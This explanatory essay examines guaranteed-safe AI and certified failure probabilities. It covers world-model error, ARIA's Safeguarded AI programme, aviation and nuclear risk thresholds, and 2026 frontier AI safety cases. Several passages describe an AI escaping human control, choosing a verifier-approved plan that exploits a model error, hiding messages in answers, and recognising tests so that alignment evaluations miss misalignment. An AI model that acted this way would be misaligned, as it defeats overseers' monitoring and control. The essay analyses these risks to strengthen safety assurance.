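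Suppose an AI system advises the operator of a chemical plant. If the model allows any action by the operator, it includes an operator who opens the wrong valve regardless of the advice, so no AI system can pass. To get a useful bound, the engineer has to exclude some actions, perhaps by assuming that the operator never disables a safety lock. But a persuasive AI system might talk the operator into disabling it. When an AI system can influence people, what they will do depends partly on the system being tested.

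### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough.

**Models can include their own uncertainty.** The verifier takes this into account, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. This works when somebody can describe the uncertainty. An engineer who knows that a push of up to 0.05 may act on the platform reports a bound of 0.04 instead of 0.01. But if nobody has thought of a push, the stated uncertainty doesn't include one. The paper's (1 − ε)^n formula likewise needs a limit ε from outside the model. Stating the uncertainty honestly can also make the guarantee useless, as happens with the platform once pushes may reach 0.1.

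**A dangerous AI system would need a good model too.** In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system escapes human control by making complicated plans and carrying them out reliably. According to this argument, if it can do that, the world must be predictable enough for people to build sufficiently accurate models as well.

The argument is a good answer to the objection that chaos makes all useful prediction impossible. A plan that depended on chaotic details would usually fail, so the most dangerous plans are those with predictable effects. A verifier with the AI system's own world model could often predict the harm from such a plan.

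Planning an attack takes much less accuracy than certifying safety, so a model that is accurate enough to plan an attack may not be accurate enough to support a certificate. Suppose a model's error is at most 0.0001 per step in total variation, and a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps. If the plan is certain to succeed in the model, it succeeds in the world at least 90 percent of the time, which is reliable enough to be very dangerous. Suppose a verifier also proves that another policy is certain to be safe for 1,000 steps in the same model. That policy's real failure probability can be as high as 9.5 percent, and certifying a failure probability of one in a million would take a model about 100,000 times as accurate.

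The planner's task is also easier because it needs to be right only about the course of action it chooses, and it can choose one that avoids whatever it doesn't understand, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every way the system could fail. The planner can also correct its mistakes as it goes. A verified controller can do this too, but its proof has to show in advance that the corrections will be enough.

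Even if a good model exists, people may not be able to use it. The AI system's knowledge may be spread across billions of numbers in a neural network, which is at best a level 1 model. Turning that knowledge into something experts can audit is a separate problem, and an AI system with harmful aims would have a reason not to help. People would also need the audited model before deploying the dangerous system.

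Finally, the argument covers only harm that the AI system can foresee. A system can also do great damage without an accurate model of the world, for example by releasing a faulty update to a widely used program.

**Every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world.** In a world model, they are at least written down, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. Testing also relies on assumptions, which can fail badly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

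Guaranteed-safe AI proposals also cite bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers with a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade, or at most about one bridge in 2,500 per year. This is good evidence that explicit models can make structures much safer. But the modern rate comes from counting collapses, and engineers reached it after learning from many failures.

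Every method needs assumptions, but some need stronger ones than others. A few test runs would expose the constant push on the platform even if no one had thought of it beforehand, whereas a reviewer given a written list of assumptions gets help only with those on the list. Most other safety methods also make weaker claims. If no one can build an accurate enough model, no method, including a model-based proof, can justify a failure probability of one in a million.

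### Moving the problem

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He maintains a popular software testing tool and considers formal verification useful as one method among several.

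His objection about the world model is harder to answer than his objection that nobody can prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters. Guaranteed-safe designs don't need a proof about the network itself, as long as the verifier checks each of the AI system's outputs or checks a simpler controller that the system has produced.

Supporters answer that a model can be sound without being exact, because it can leave many details open. To prove that a machine won't overheat, for example, an engineer only needs to know that its temperature stays below some limit, not exactly what it will be. Some critics reply that nobody will find limits that are both true and useful for the systems that matter most.

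Which side is right depends on the quantity being bounded. Engineers know from long experience how hot a motor can get, and they can add a wide margin with little downside. There is no comparable limit on what an argument can persuade people to do. Any such limit is also a claim about the world. If a blocked fan lets the motor get hotter than the model allows, the overapproximation is no longer sound.

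#### A machine that makes DNA

The dispute is clearest for DNA synthesis machines, which terrorists could use to make a virus. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagine that such machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI systems which design biological molecules would have to prove their designs safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

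Defenders have suggested two ways to make the task smaller. One is to overapproximate. A verifier would compare every protein that a virus could make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would still need very accurate models of how proteins interact, and it would cover only one kind of harm, since a sequence could pass and still encode a poison or a wheat pathogen.

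The other way is to have a biosafety board approve a list of DNA sequences and to prove only that the machine will never make anything else. The proof then doesn't require a model of the human body, because the board judges by ordinary means which sequences are safe. This guarantee is much more believable, but also much weaker than a proof that the DNA is harmless.

#### Shorter horizons

Another proposal is to verify only a short stretch of the future at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Supporters also recommend a design called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller, possibly an AI system that nobody understands, with a simple backup. Before each action, a program checks only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety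 afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over.

On the platform, the backup could be the earlier fallback, which can handle pushes of up to 0.2 if it takes over within 0.4 of the mark. The program would allow the AI system's next move only if the platform would still be within 0.4 of the mark after any such push, with some allowance for noise. The program would not need to predict the AI system's later moves.

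This is a real simplification, and remeasuring the position at every step keeps errors in the predicted position from building up. But the risks still add up, and with a model error of 0.0001 per step, 500 two-step checks again allow a total failure probability of 9.5 percent.

The design also relies more on the model of the backup, which has to be accurate for as long as recovery takes, and it works only when recovery is possible. A backup controller can return a platform to its mark, but it can't recall a dangerous recipe that an AI system has already published.

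#### Monitoring, and limits on choice

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a runtime monitor with a backup controller, since switching a system off may be unsafe, as with the controller of a moving car. The guarantee is conditional on the model being accurate, so it makes sense to check the model while the system runs. Some critics see a contradiction because anyone who trusted the guarantee would not need a monitor, but this objection overlooks that condition. The monitor won't help, however, if the first sign of a model error is the disaster itself.

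A more unusual safeguard limits what the AI system can choose, because a proof that covers all the plans in the model gives less protection when a capable adversary chooses among them. Suppose a million plans pass the verifier, and one would cause harm because of an error in the model. A program picking at random would almost never choose that plan, but an AI system that had noticed the error could choose it on purpose.

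Supporters propose that the proof should also show that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI system could then only give that solution or decline to answer. They suggest this mainly to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers, but it would also make errors in the world model harder to exploit. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so the designers would have to add rules that leave only one.

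#### Staying with what science understands

Supporters concede that these methods suit some fields much better than others. They name power grids and supply chains as good candidates, because scientists and engineers understand these systems well and chaotic dynamics don't dominate their behavior. They don't expect to prove that a chatbot is safe, since nobody can formally specify safety for everything people might discuss.

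Restricting the proposals to narrow tasks makes the certified failure probabilities more credible, but it weakens the case for needing them. Critics complain that supporters justify the research by the danger of very powerful general AI systems, then defend its feasibility with narrow engineering tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues include more ambitious examples, such as a household robot, a medical adviser and an AI system that designs climate interventions. For these, they list what a world model would have to contain but don't show how to build one.

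The best argument for narrow uses is that their benefits can accumulate. A power grid that is hard to attack is valuable whichever AI system attacks it, and many separate verified systems could protect a good part of a country's infrastructure. This would reduce the damage a dangerous AI system could do, but it would not quantify the risk from the system itself.

### Proofs about computers

Tegmark and Omohundro's more modest proposals concern computers, where the gap is smallest. They would require important programs to be proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The computer would run a program only after checking that its proof is valid. A powerful AI system could write both the program and the proof, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small, simple checker can catch a false proof.

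In guaranteed-safe AI proposals, neural networks would help find algorithms and proofs but would not be part of most of the finished programs. An AI system might learn how to do a task, and another program would then turn what it learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check.

One of the proposals' first targets is login security. The requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally, and proving it takes no model of the economy or the human body. This works mainly because engineers design computers to follow a formal description, whereas the floor under the platform follows no description that anyone wrote. When a computer departs from its description, the manufacturer has made a mistake or somebody has tampered with it, and engineers can look for both.

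The proof does not cover some of the world. A thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the system still meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also recount that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros for 15 years. A verified lock with that code would have met its specification.

They also make the much broader claim that an AI system can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes, and that its owners could therefore make sure it never lies or invents a biological weapon. The premise is true of mathematics, but proving that something is impossible in a model doesn't prove that it is impossible in the world, and neither lying nor a biological weapon has a formal definition as clear as that of a login. They also say that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. This is nearly true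 of digital systems, but nobody has come close to doing it for social systems.

### The ARIA programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, search for a proof that a controller meets its specification in that model, and train the controller so that such a proof is possible.

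In this plan, teams of people would audit the models, and the verifier would then treat the audited models as "ground truth" about what might happen in deployment. This corresponds to level 3, with all the trust placed in the audit. The programme was meant to show that a verified AI system could outperform existing methods in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

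It had three parts. One would develop the language and tools for models and proofs. Another would train a controller with proven safety bounds and show that it outperformed uncertified ones, but only in simulation. Only the remaining part, which aimed at use in a real organisation, could have provided evidence about whether the model matched the world.

#### What changed, and why

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that ARIA had cancelled its selection of a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, had been about to choose the team but expected no applicant to succeed. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway.

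Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the new plan in May 2026 as the programme's next director. The stated reasons for the main changes were:

| Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Move £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof | AI was improving faster than expected |
| Aim to make society more resilient, not to win international agreement on gatekeepers | Such an agreement had become less likely |
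| Start with cybersecurity | The need is urgent, and AI could greatly extend what verification can do there |
| Check some scientific models for consistency instead of correctness | These fields have mixed evidence and uncertain causes |

Only the last of these reasons concerns errors in world models, so the change of course was not an admission that the models were too inaccurate. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

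Dalrymple's thesis had already asked for a modelling language that could express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann keeps this aim. Such a language could express the earlier proof for the platform, in which the noise has a probability distribution but the push has only an upper limit. As with infra-Bayesianism, the true behaviour must still lie within what the engineer has written down.

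The move to cybersecurity makes the gap smaller, although ARIA chose it for other reasons. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections that now run over the internet between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The world model for a firewall consists mostly of the software, the hardware and a list of what an attacker can do. That list may be incomplete, but it is far shorter than a model of a national grid.

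In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is better evidence than most certified numbers have, because the testers could try attacks that the proofs did not cover. It supports the claim that verified software can be hard to break into, but not a particular failure probability.

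Consistency is a much weaker goal than correctness. Ammann mentions it for fields such as climate science, epidemiology and economics, where the aim is to make models easier to audit, not to certify an autonomous machine. Presumably a verifier would check that the parts of a model don't contradict one another or the evidence, which can expose many mistakes. But a consistent model can still be wrong, as the level-floor model was even though it fitted every observation taken near the mark. A failure probability from such a model would need separate evidence before anyone relied on it.

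Ammann also expects that, as AI systems take over proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review. The new plan therefore includes tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare observations with the model during operation. Another open problem is how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system in front of them, because a valid certificate for one machine does not cover another with a different chip or a later version of the software.

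#### Results so far

Much of the funded work is still theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects led by Alessandro Abate, on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe, on supermartingale certificates for more complicated specifications. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory has closed. The theory teams were to produce a joint, dissertation-length definition of the new modelling languages. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on how to combine stability proofs for the parts of a system.

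Better ways to combine proofs would help with large systems, but each part would still depend on its own assumptions about the world. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann wants its applications to provide "credible proof points" by then. In late 2026, ARIA was still inviting proposals for the cybersecurity work. The most useful result for the gap between model and world would be a verified system that has run long enough to compare its failures with its certified bound.

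## Which decisions can a model-relative number support?

People usually have to act on a certified failure probability long before the system has run enough to test it. How accurate the model must be depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe needs a much more accurate model than an engineer looking for mistakes in a controller.

| Use of the number | Model errors that matter | Model errors that cancel or do little harm |
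|---|---|---|
| Finding design flaws | Those that hide the flaw | Most wrong numerical values |
| Comparing two designs | Those that affect the designs differently | Those that change both failure probabilities by the same factor |
| A contract with stated conditions | Conditions that nobody wrote down or can check in time | Anything that stays within the conditions |
| Meeting a licensing threshold | Any that hide a real failure rate above the threshold | Those also present in the calculations that set the threshold |
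| Accepting a risk of catastrophe | Any that make the bound too low | Only those that make the bound too high |

### Finding flaws and comparing designs

Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the controller moves the platform 10% further from the mark at each step instead of closer to it. The expected danger level after one step is then 1.21x² + 0.0001. Far from the mark, the danger level rises steeply whatever the noise, so the proof attempt exposes the mistake even if the engineer has the noise wrong by a factor of ten. The engineer needs only the state where the condition fails, not the bound, and can confirm the flaw by reading the code. A proof attempt that models the floor as level still can't expose a controller that is too weak for a slope.

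Comparing designs requires more of the model. Suppose a supplier offers a smaller motor for the platform. It vibrates less, which halves the standard deviation of the disturbances to 0.005, but it moves the platform only a twentieth of the way back at each step.

| World | Original motor | Smaller motor |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled, certified bound | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Noise doubled, certified bound | 0.04 | 0.01 |
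| Constant push of 0.06, actual failure probability | below 10^−60 | about 1 |

The smaller motor looks four times safer, and it still does if the noise is twice as strong as assumed, because that error multiplies both bounds by four. A push of 0.06 reverses the ranking. The original motor balances this push at 0.6 from the mark. The smaller one would balance it only at 1.2, which is beyond the failure line, so the platform fails after about 35 steps. This error doesn't cancel out of the comparison, because the motors differ in how strongly they resist a push.

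Even when two certified failure probabilities are in the right order, their ratio may mean little, because the chance that their shared model is wrong can be far larger than either of them.

### A contract with conditions

The platform's manufacturer could promise a failure probability of at most 0.04 over 100 steps if the noise is as modelled and no push exceeds 0.05. The customer would be responsible for the floor. Nobody would have to know what causes the pushes. If the platform failed much more often than promised on a floor that met the push limit, the manufacturer would be at fault.

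This works well if both sides can check the conditions and the customer can stop the platform when one of them fails. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-million jolt, the condition and the platform fail at the same moment, so the contract determines who pays but doesn't prevent the accident.

### Notional probabilities in building codes

Structural engineers partly avoid the need for a number that is right in absolute terms, which a licensing threshold seems to require. The European standard EN 1990, *Basis of structural design* (2002), recommends a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for the main parts of ordinary buildings such as homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 14,000 under a normal distribution. According to a note in the standard, such probabilities are "notional" values for calibrating the code and comparing the reliability of structures,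 and do not necessarily represent actual failure rates. One reason for the difference is that the calculation leaves out human error, which strongly affects how often structures fail.

Most of the safety factors in the European codes come from long experience of building. Engineers can calculate the notional failure probability of structures that have proved acceptable, then require about the same probability for a new one. If the model understates the strength of gales equally for both, the error largely cancels because it also affected the target.

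The cancellation depends on the new structure resembling the old ones. A bridge made of an unfamiliar material might meet the target and still be much more dangerous, because it might fail in ways older bridges never did. For a new kind of AI system, there are no similar systems with an acceptable record against which to calibrate a notional target.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation has the best-known target of this kind. For large aeroplanes, a failure condition that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as an average probability of about 10^−9 or less per flight hour. AMC 25.1309, the guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes with this rule, explains where the figure comes from:

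1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per ten million hours.
3. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10^−7 equally among them gives 10^−9 for each.

So the target applies to one failure condition at a time, not to the whole aircraft, and it started from counted accidents.

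A manufacturer can't meet the rule just by calculating a low failure probability. No single failure may be catastrophic, and designers have to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however low its calculated probability of failure. An aircraft that relies on one component with a calculated failure probability of 10^−9 per hour has no other protection if the calculation is wrong. With two independent components at 3 × 10^−5 each, the probability that both fail is about the same, and if the figure for one of them is ten times too low, that probability is still only 9 × 10^−9. The single-failure rule therefore limits the effect of one wrong estimate. It helps less against an error that affects both components, so under the guidance, they should also be isolated from each other.

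The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular AC 25.1309-1A (1988) states that its probability methods generally don't apply to software, because assessing the number and kinds of remaining errors isn't feasible. Developers instead follow a process of reviews and tests that is stricter for software whose failure would be more serious. Neural network controllers pose the same difficulty, and arguably a worse one, because nobody wrote their rules. A certificate could partly address this by proving how the controller behaves in a model, but it would not supply the missing failure rate.

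### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1999 white paper on risk-informed and performance-based regulation distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which rely solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, from "risk-informed" decisions, which consider those results together with other factors. The Commission considers the uncertainties in reactor risk assessments too large to endorse the risk-based approach. One uncertainty it names is completeness, or whether the assessment includes everything that matters.

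Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this policy to changes a plant's owner proposes. If a change raises the calculated frequency of core damage by less than 10^−6 per reactor-year, the regulator will generally consider it without a detailed calculation of the plant's total risk. For an increase between 10^−6 and 10^−5, the owner must give reasonable assurance that the total frequency is below 10^−4. The change also has to comply with existing rules, keep adequate safety margins and preserve defence in depth (several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing). Afterwards, the owner has to monitor the change's effects.

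Because the guide focuses on increases in risk, some errors cancel. Suppose the owner wants to inspect a pump less often, and the modeled risk of core damage rises from 3 × 10^−5 to 3.05 × 10^−5. If the model leaves out a flood risk of 10^−4, its total is less than a quarter of the true figure. The increase of 5 × 10^−7 is still right if the pump plays no part in a flood. If the reactor depends on the pump for cooling during a flood, the real increase could be far larger, and the other requirements become the main protection.

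These fields can correct their models using records of buildings, flights and reactor-years, though they have sometimes done so only after a disaster. For a new kind of catastrophe, there may be no similar cases. The decision depends on the absolute probability of harm, so model errors do not cancel. If disaster could be certain when the model is wrong, 99.9 percent confidence in a bound of 10^−9 supports an overall bound of only about one in 1,000, by the earlier formula x + y − xy. Some people will still have to choose between a system with such a risk and a safer alternative.

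### Choosing when every model may be wrong

Economists have developed a rule for choices of this kind. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start with a set Q of "structured" models, which somebody has a substantive reason to propose. All other probability distributions are "unstructured". They have no scientific motivation and serve only to represent ways in which the structured models might be wrong. The value of an action f is

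V(f) = min over all p of {expected utility of f under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q)}.

The penalty function c is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. An imagined opponent who tries to make the action look bad may choose any distribution, but c penalizes any move away from the nearest structured model.

The most convenient penalty is λ times the KL divergence of p from q. The minimum then has a simple formula that uses only the structured models:

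V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[e^(−u(f)/λ)],

where u(f) is the utility of the outcome. A small λ makes it cheap to move away from the models, so it represents a strong fear that they are wrong.

Suppose an operator can run a machine at full speed or at reduced speed. Full speed has a utility of 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if the machine fails. Reduced speed always has a utility of 6 and can't lead to failure. There is one structured model, and it gives a failure probability of 0.001 at full speed. The expected utility of full speed is

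0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99,

so an operator who trusts the model chooses full speed. With the penalty, the opponent multiplies the odds of failure by e^(1,010/λ), where 1,010 is the difference in utility between success and failure:

| λ | Failure probability the opponent chooses | Value of full speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.001 | 9.0 | Full speed |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 8.3 | Full speed |
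| 500 | 0.0075 | 6.7 | Full speed |
| 300 | 0.028 | 1.7 | Reduced speed |

The choice changes when λ is about 434. The value of reduced speed stays at 6 because its outcome doesn't depend on the model.

#### Which model, or none of them

When λ is infinite, the opponent can choose only among the structured models, and the rule becomes the ordinary worst case over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude neutral towards misspecification. Certifying against a set of models follows the same rule, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the true model is outside the set.

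If there are several structured models, an action may be better than the alternative under one and worse under another, even after the penalty. Suppose a second model gives a failure probability of 0.0001. With a λ of 300, full speed is worth 9.2 under this model and 1.7 under the first, compared with 6 for reduced speed. The consistency axiom behind the rule requires the operator to choose any action that does better under every structured model, but neither speed does. The caution axiom then requires the operator to take the sure outcome, which is reduced speed.

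*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats this as only the most cautious way to combine the models. It separates the fear that all the models are wrong from the attitude towards disagreement among them. For example, an operator could keep the penalty but average over the models. With weights of 90 percent on the more favourable model and 10 percent on the other, full speed is worth 8.4, and the operator chooses it.

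#### Certified numbers in the rule

The rule doesn't specify λ, and a value that works for ordinary risks may do almost nothing when the certified probability is tiny. With a λ of 300, the opponent always multiplies the odds of failure by 29. If the model's failure probability is 10^−9, the opponent can raise it only to 2.9 × 10^−8, and full speed is worth almost exactly 10. The operator would choose reduced speed only if λ were below about 56. Keeping λ at 300 here is the same mistake as adding a safety margin in proportion to a certified figure.

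If every structured model gives failure probability zero, no finite λ helps, because KL divergence gives an infinite penalty to any distribution in which an event ruled out by the model can happen. An operator with a proof like the racing car's, which gives a crash probability zero, would therefore ignore crashes however much they feared misspecification. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping one of their axioms allows penalties that stay finite in such cases. Somebody would then have to decide how heavily to penalise an event that every model rules out.

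The better remedy is for the operator to add a model to Q that represents the specific doubt. If an undetected fault raises the failure probability to 0.001 in that model, the value of full speed at a λ of 300 falls back to 1.7.

For comparisons between designs, the theory is more reassuring. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) prove that if all the structured models consider one event at least as likely as another, the decision maker still prefers to bet on the more likely event, however small λ is. Suppose two designs have the same utility if they succeed and the same lower utility if they fail. The expectation in the formula is then

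e^(−success/λ) + q(failure) × (e^(−failure/λ) − e^(−success/λ)),

where "success" and "failure" in the exponents are the two utilities. This rises with the failure probability, so the value of the design falls. The design that is safer under every structured model therefore always wins. Fear of misspecification can change the choice only if the models disagree or the stakes differ, as they do between the two speeds.

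This rule describes how a cautious person should choose, given Q, but it doesn't show that the chosen design is safer in the world. If every model in Q has a level floor, the rule selects the smaller motor for any λ, and that motor fails every time on the tilted floor.

### Safety cases for frontier AI in 2026

The main safety documents from AI developers in 2026 do not rely on certified failure probabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It expects that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

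The guidelines consist mostly of safeguards and procedures. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case should cover training for alignment, containment in a sandbox and live monitoring. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. There must also be a plan to pause every affected run if something invalidates the safety case, such as a newly discovered security hole.

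This is in effect a conditional contract plus design rules like those in aviation, without a failure probability. It seems reasonable to establish the conditions and rules before the probability, because a pause rule is useful even if nobody can say how likely a disaster is. Without a pause rule, a certified probability would still be in force after its assumptions had failed.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring as defence in depth. As with aircraft components, these layers add less protection if one error can defeat several of them.

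#### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic, another leading AI developer, uses words to express likelihood in the main claims of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One claim is that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on different grounds, including experience with earlier models and alignment test results.

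The stronger conclusion depends on how independent these four arguments are. Suppose each one alone would lower the probability from 50 to 20 percent. If they are independent, together they lower it to 0.4 percent. If they all fail whenever a model recognises that it is being tested, the probability may stay close to 20 percent. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that the model may be more aware of tests than the company believes.

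The report also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, which is close to the claim that "the model holds" in the two-part formula. Stating this claim separately lets a reviewer challenge it directly.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

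That last doubt matters more than the wording of any one claim. Suppose a method produces a low risk estimate 99 percent of the time when the true risk is low, and 90 percent of the time when the true risk is high. A low estimate then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.1.

In METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but consider it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold can trigger more precautions even if no one has agreed on a probability of catastrophe.

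#### Where the system ends

One objection to using these methods for AI is that safety engineering assumes a known system boundary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". This definition doesn't require a probability, but it does require someone to specify the system and where it will operate.

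Engineers can list an aircraft's parts and the conditions it will fly in. An AI agent with internet access can write new programs, use other companies' services and persuade people to act for it. These actions change what belongs to the system, so a failure probability for the original system may leave out most of the ways the agent can do harm.

Developers can answer part of this objection by enforcing a boundary around the agent. In a sandbox without network access, a claim about which messages can leave is much easier to state and check than a claim about everything the agent might do in the world. A certificate for the sandbox could be valuable, but people still read the agent's answers and act on them, so the certificate would have to either cover what those people do or explicitly exclude it.

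### What a report of the number has to state

A reader can use a certified failure probability only if they can tell which of these decisions it was meant for and what would make it false. For the platform, a usable report could look like this, with an invented figure for the doubt about the model:

| Item | Statement for the platform |
|---|---|
| Failure and horizon | Reaching one unit from the mark within 100 steps, after starting at the mark |
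| Certified bound | 0.01, for one run |
| Assumptions the proof uses | The controller moves the platform a tenth of the way back at each step; disturbances have mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.01, whatever has happened before |
| Evidence for them | 100 measured disturbances, all near the mark and on one floor |
| Effect of a wrong assumption | A constant push of up to 0.05 raises the bound to 0.04; at 0.1 there is no useful bound |
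| Doubt outside the bound | A 2 percent chance that an assumption is false, in the judgement of two named reviewers; if that means certain failure, the total is 0.03 |
| Monitoring and expiry | Stop if the monitor detects a push; repeat the analysis after any change to the motor, floor or software |
| Intended use | Comparing controllers for this motor on this floor |

If the bound comes from a posterior or a set of models, the report also has to list the candidates or define the set. If it comes from data, the report has to state the confidence level and how the engineer collected the samples. If nobody has estimated the doubt that the bound doesn't cover, the report should state that in the row, because readers would take a blank to mean zero.

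A buyer who wants to use the platform on a different floor can see from this information that all the measurements come from the old floor. They would learn more by measuring the push on the new floor than from a tighter proof.
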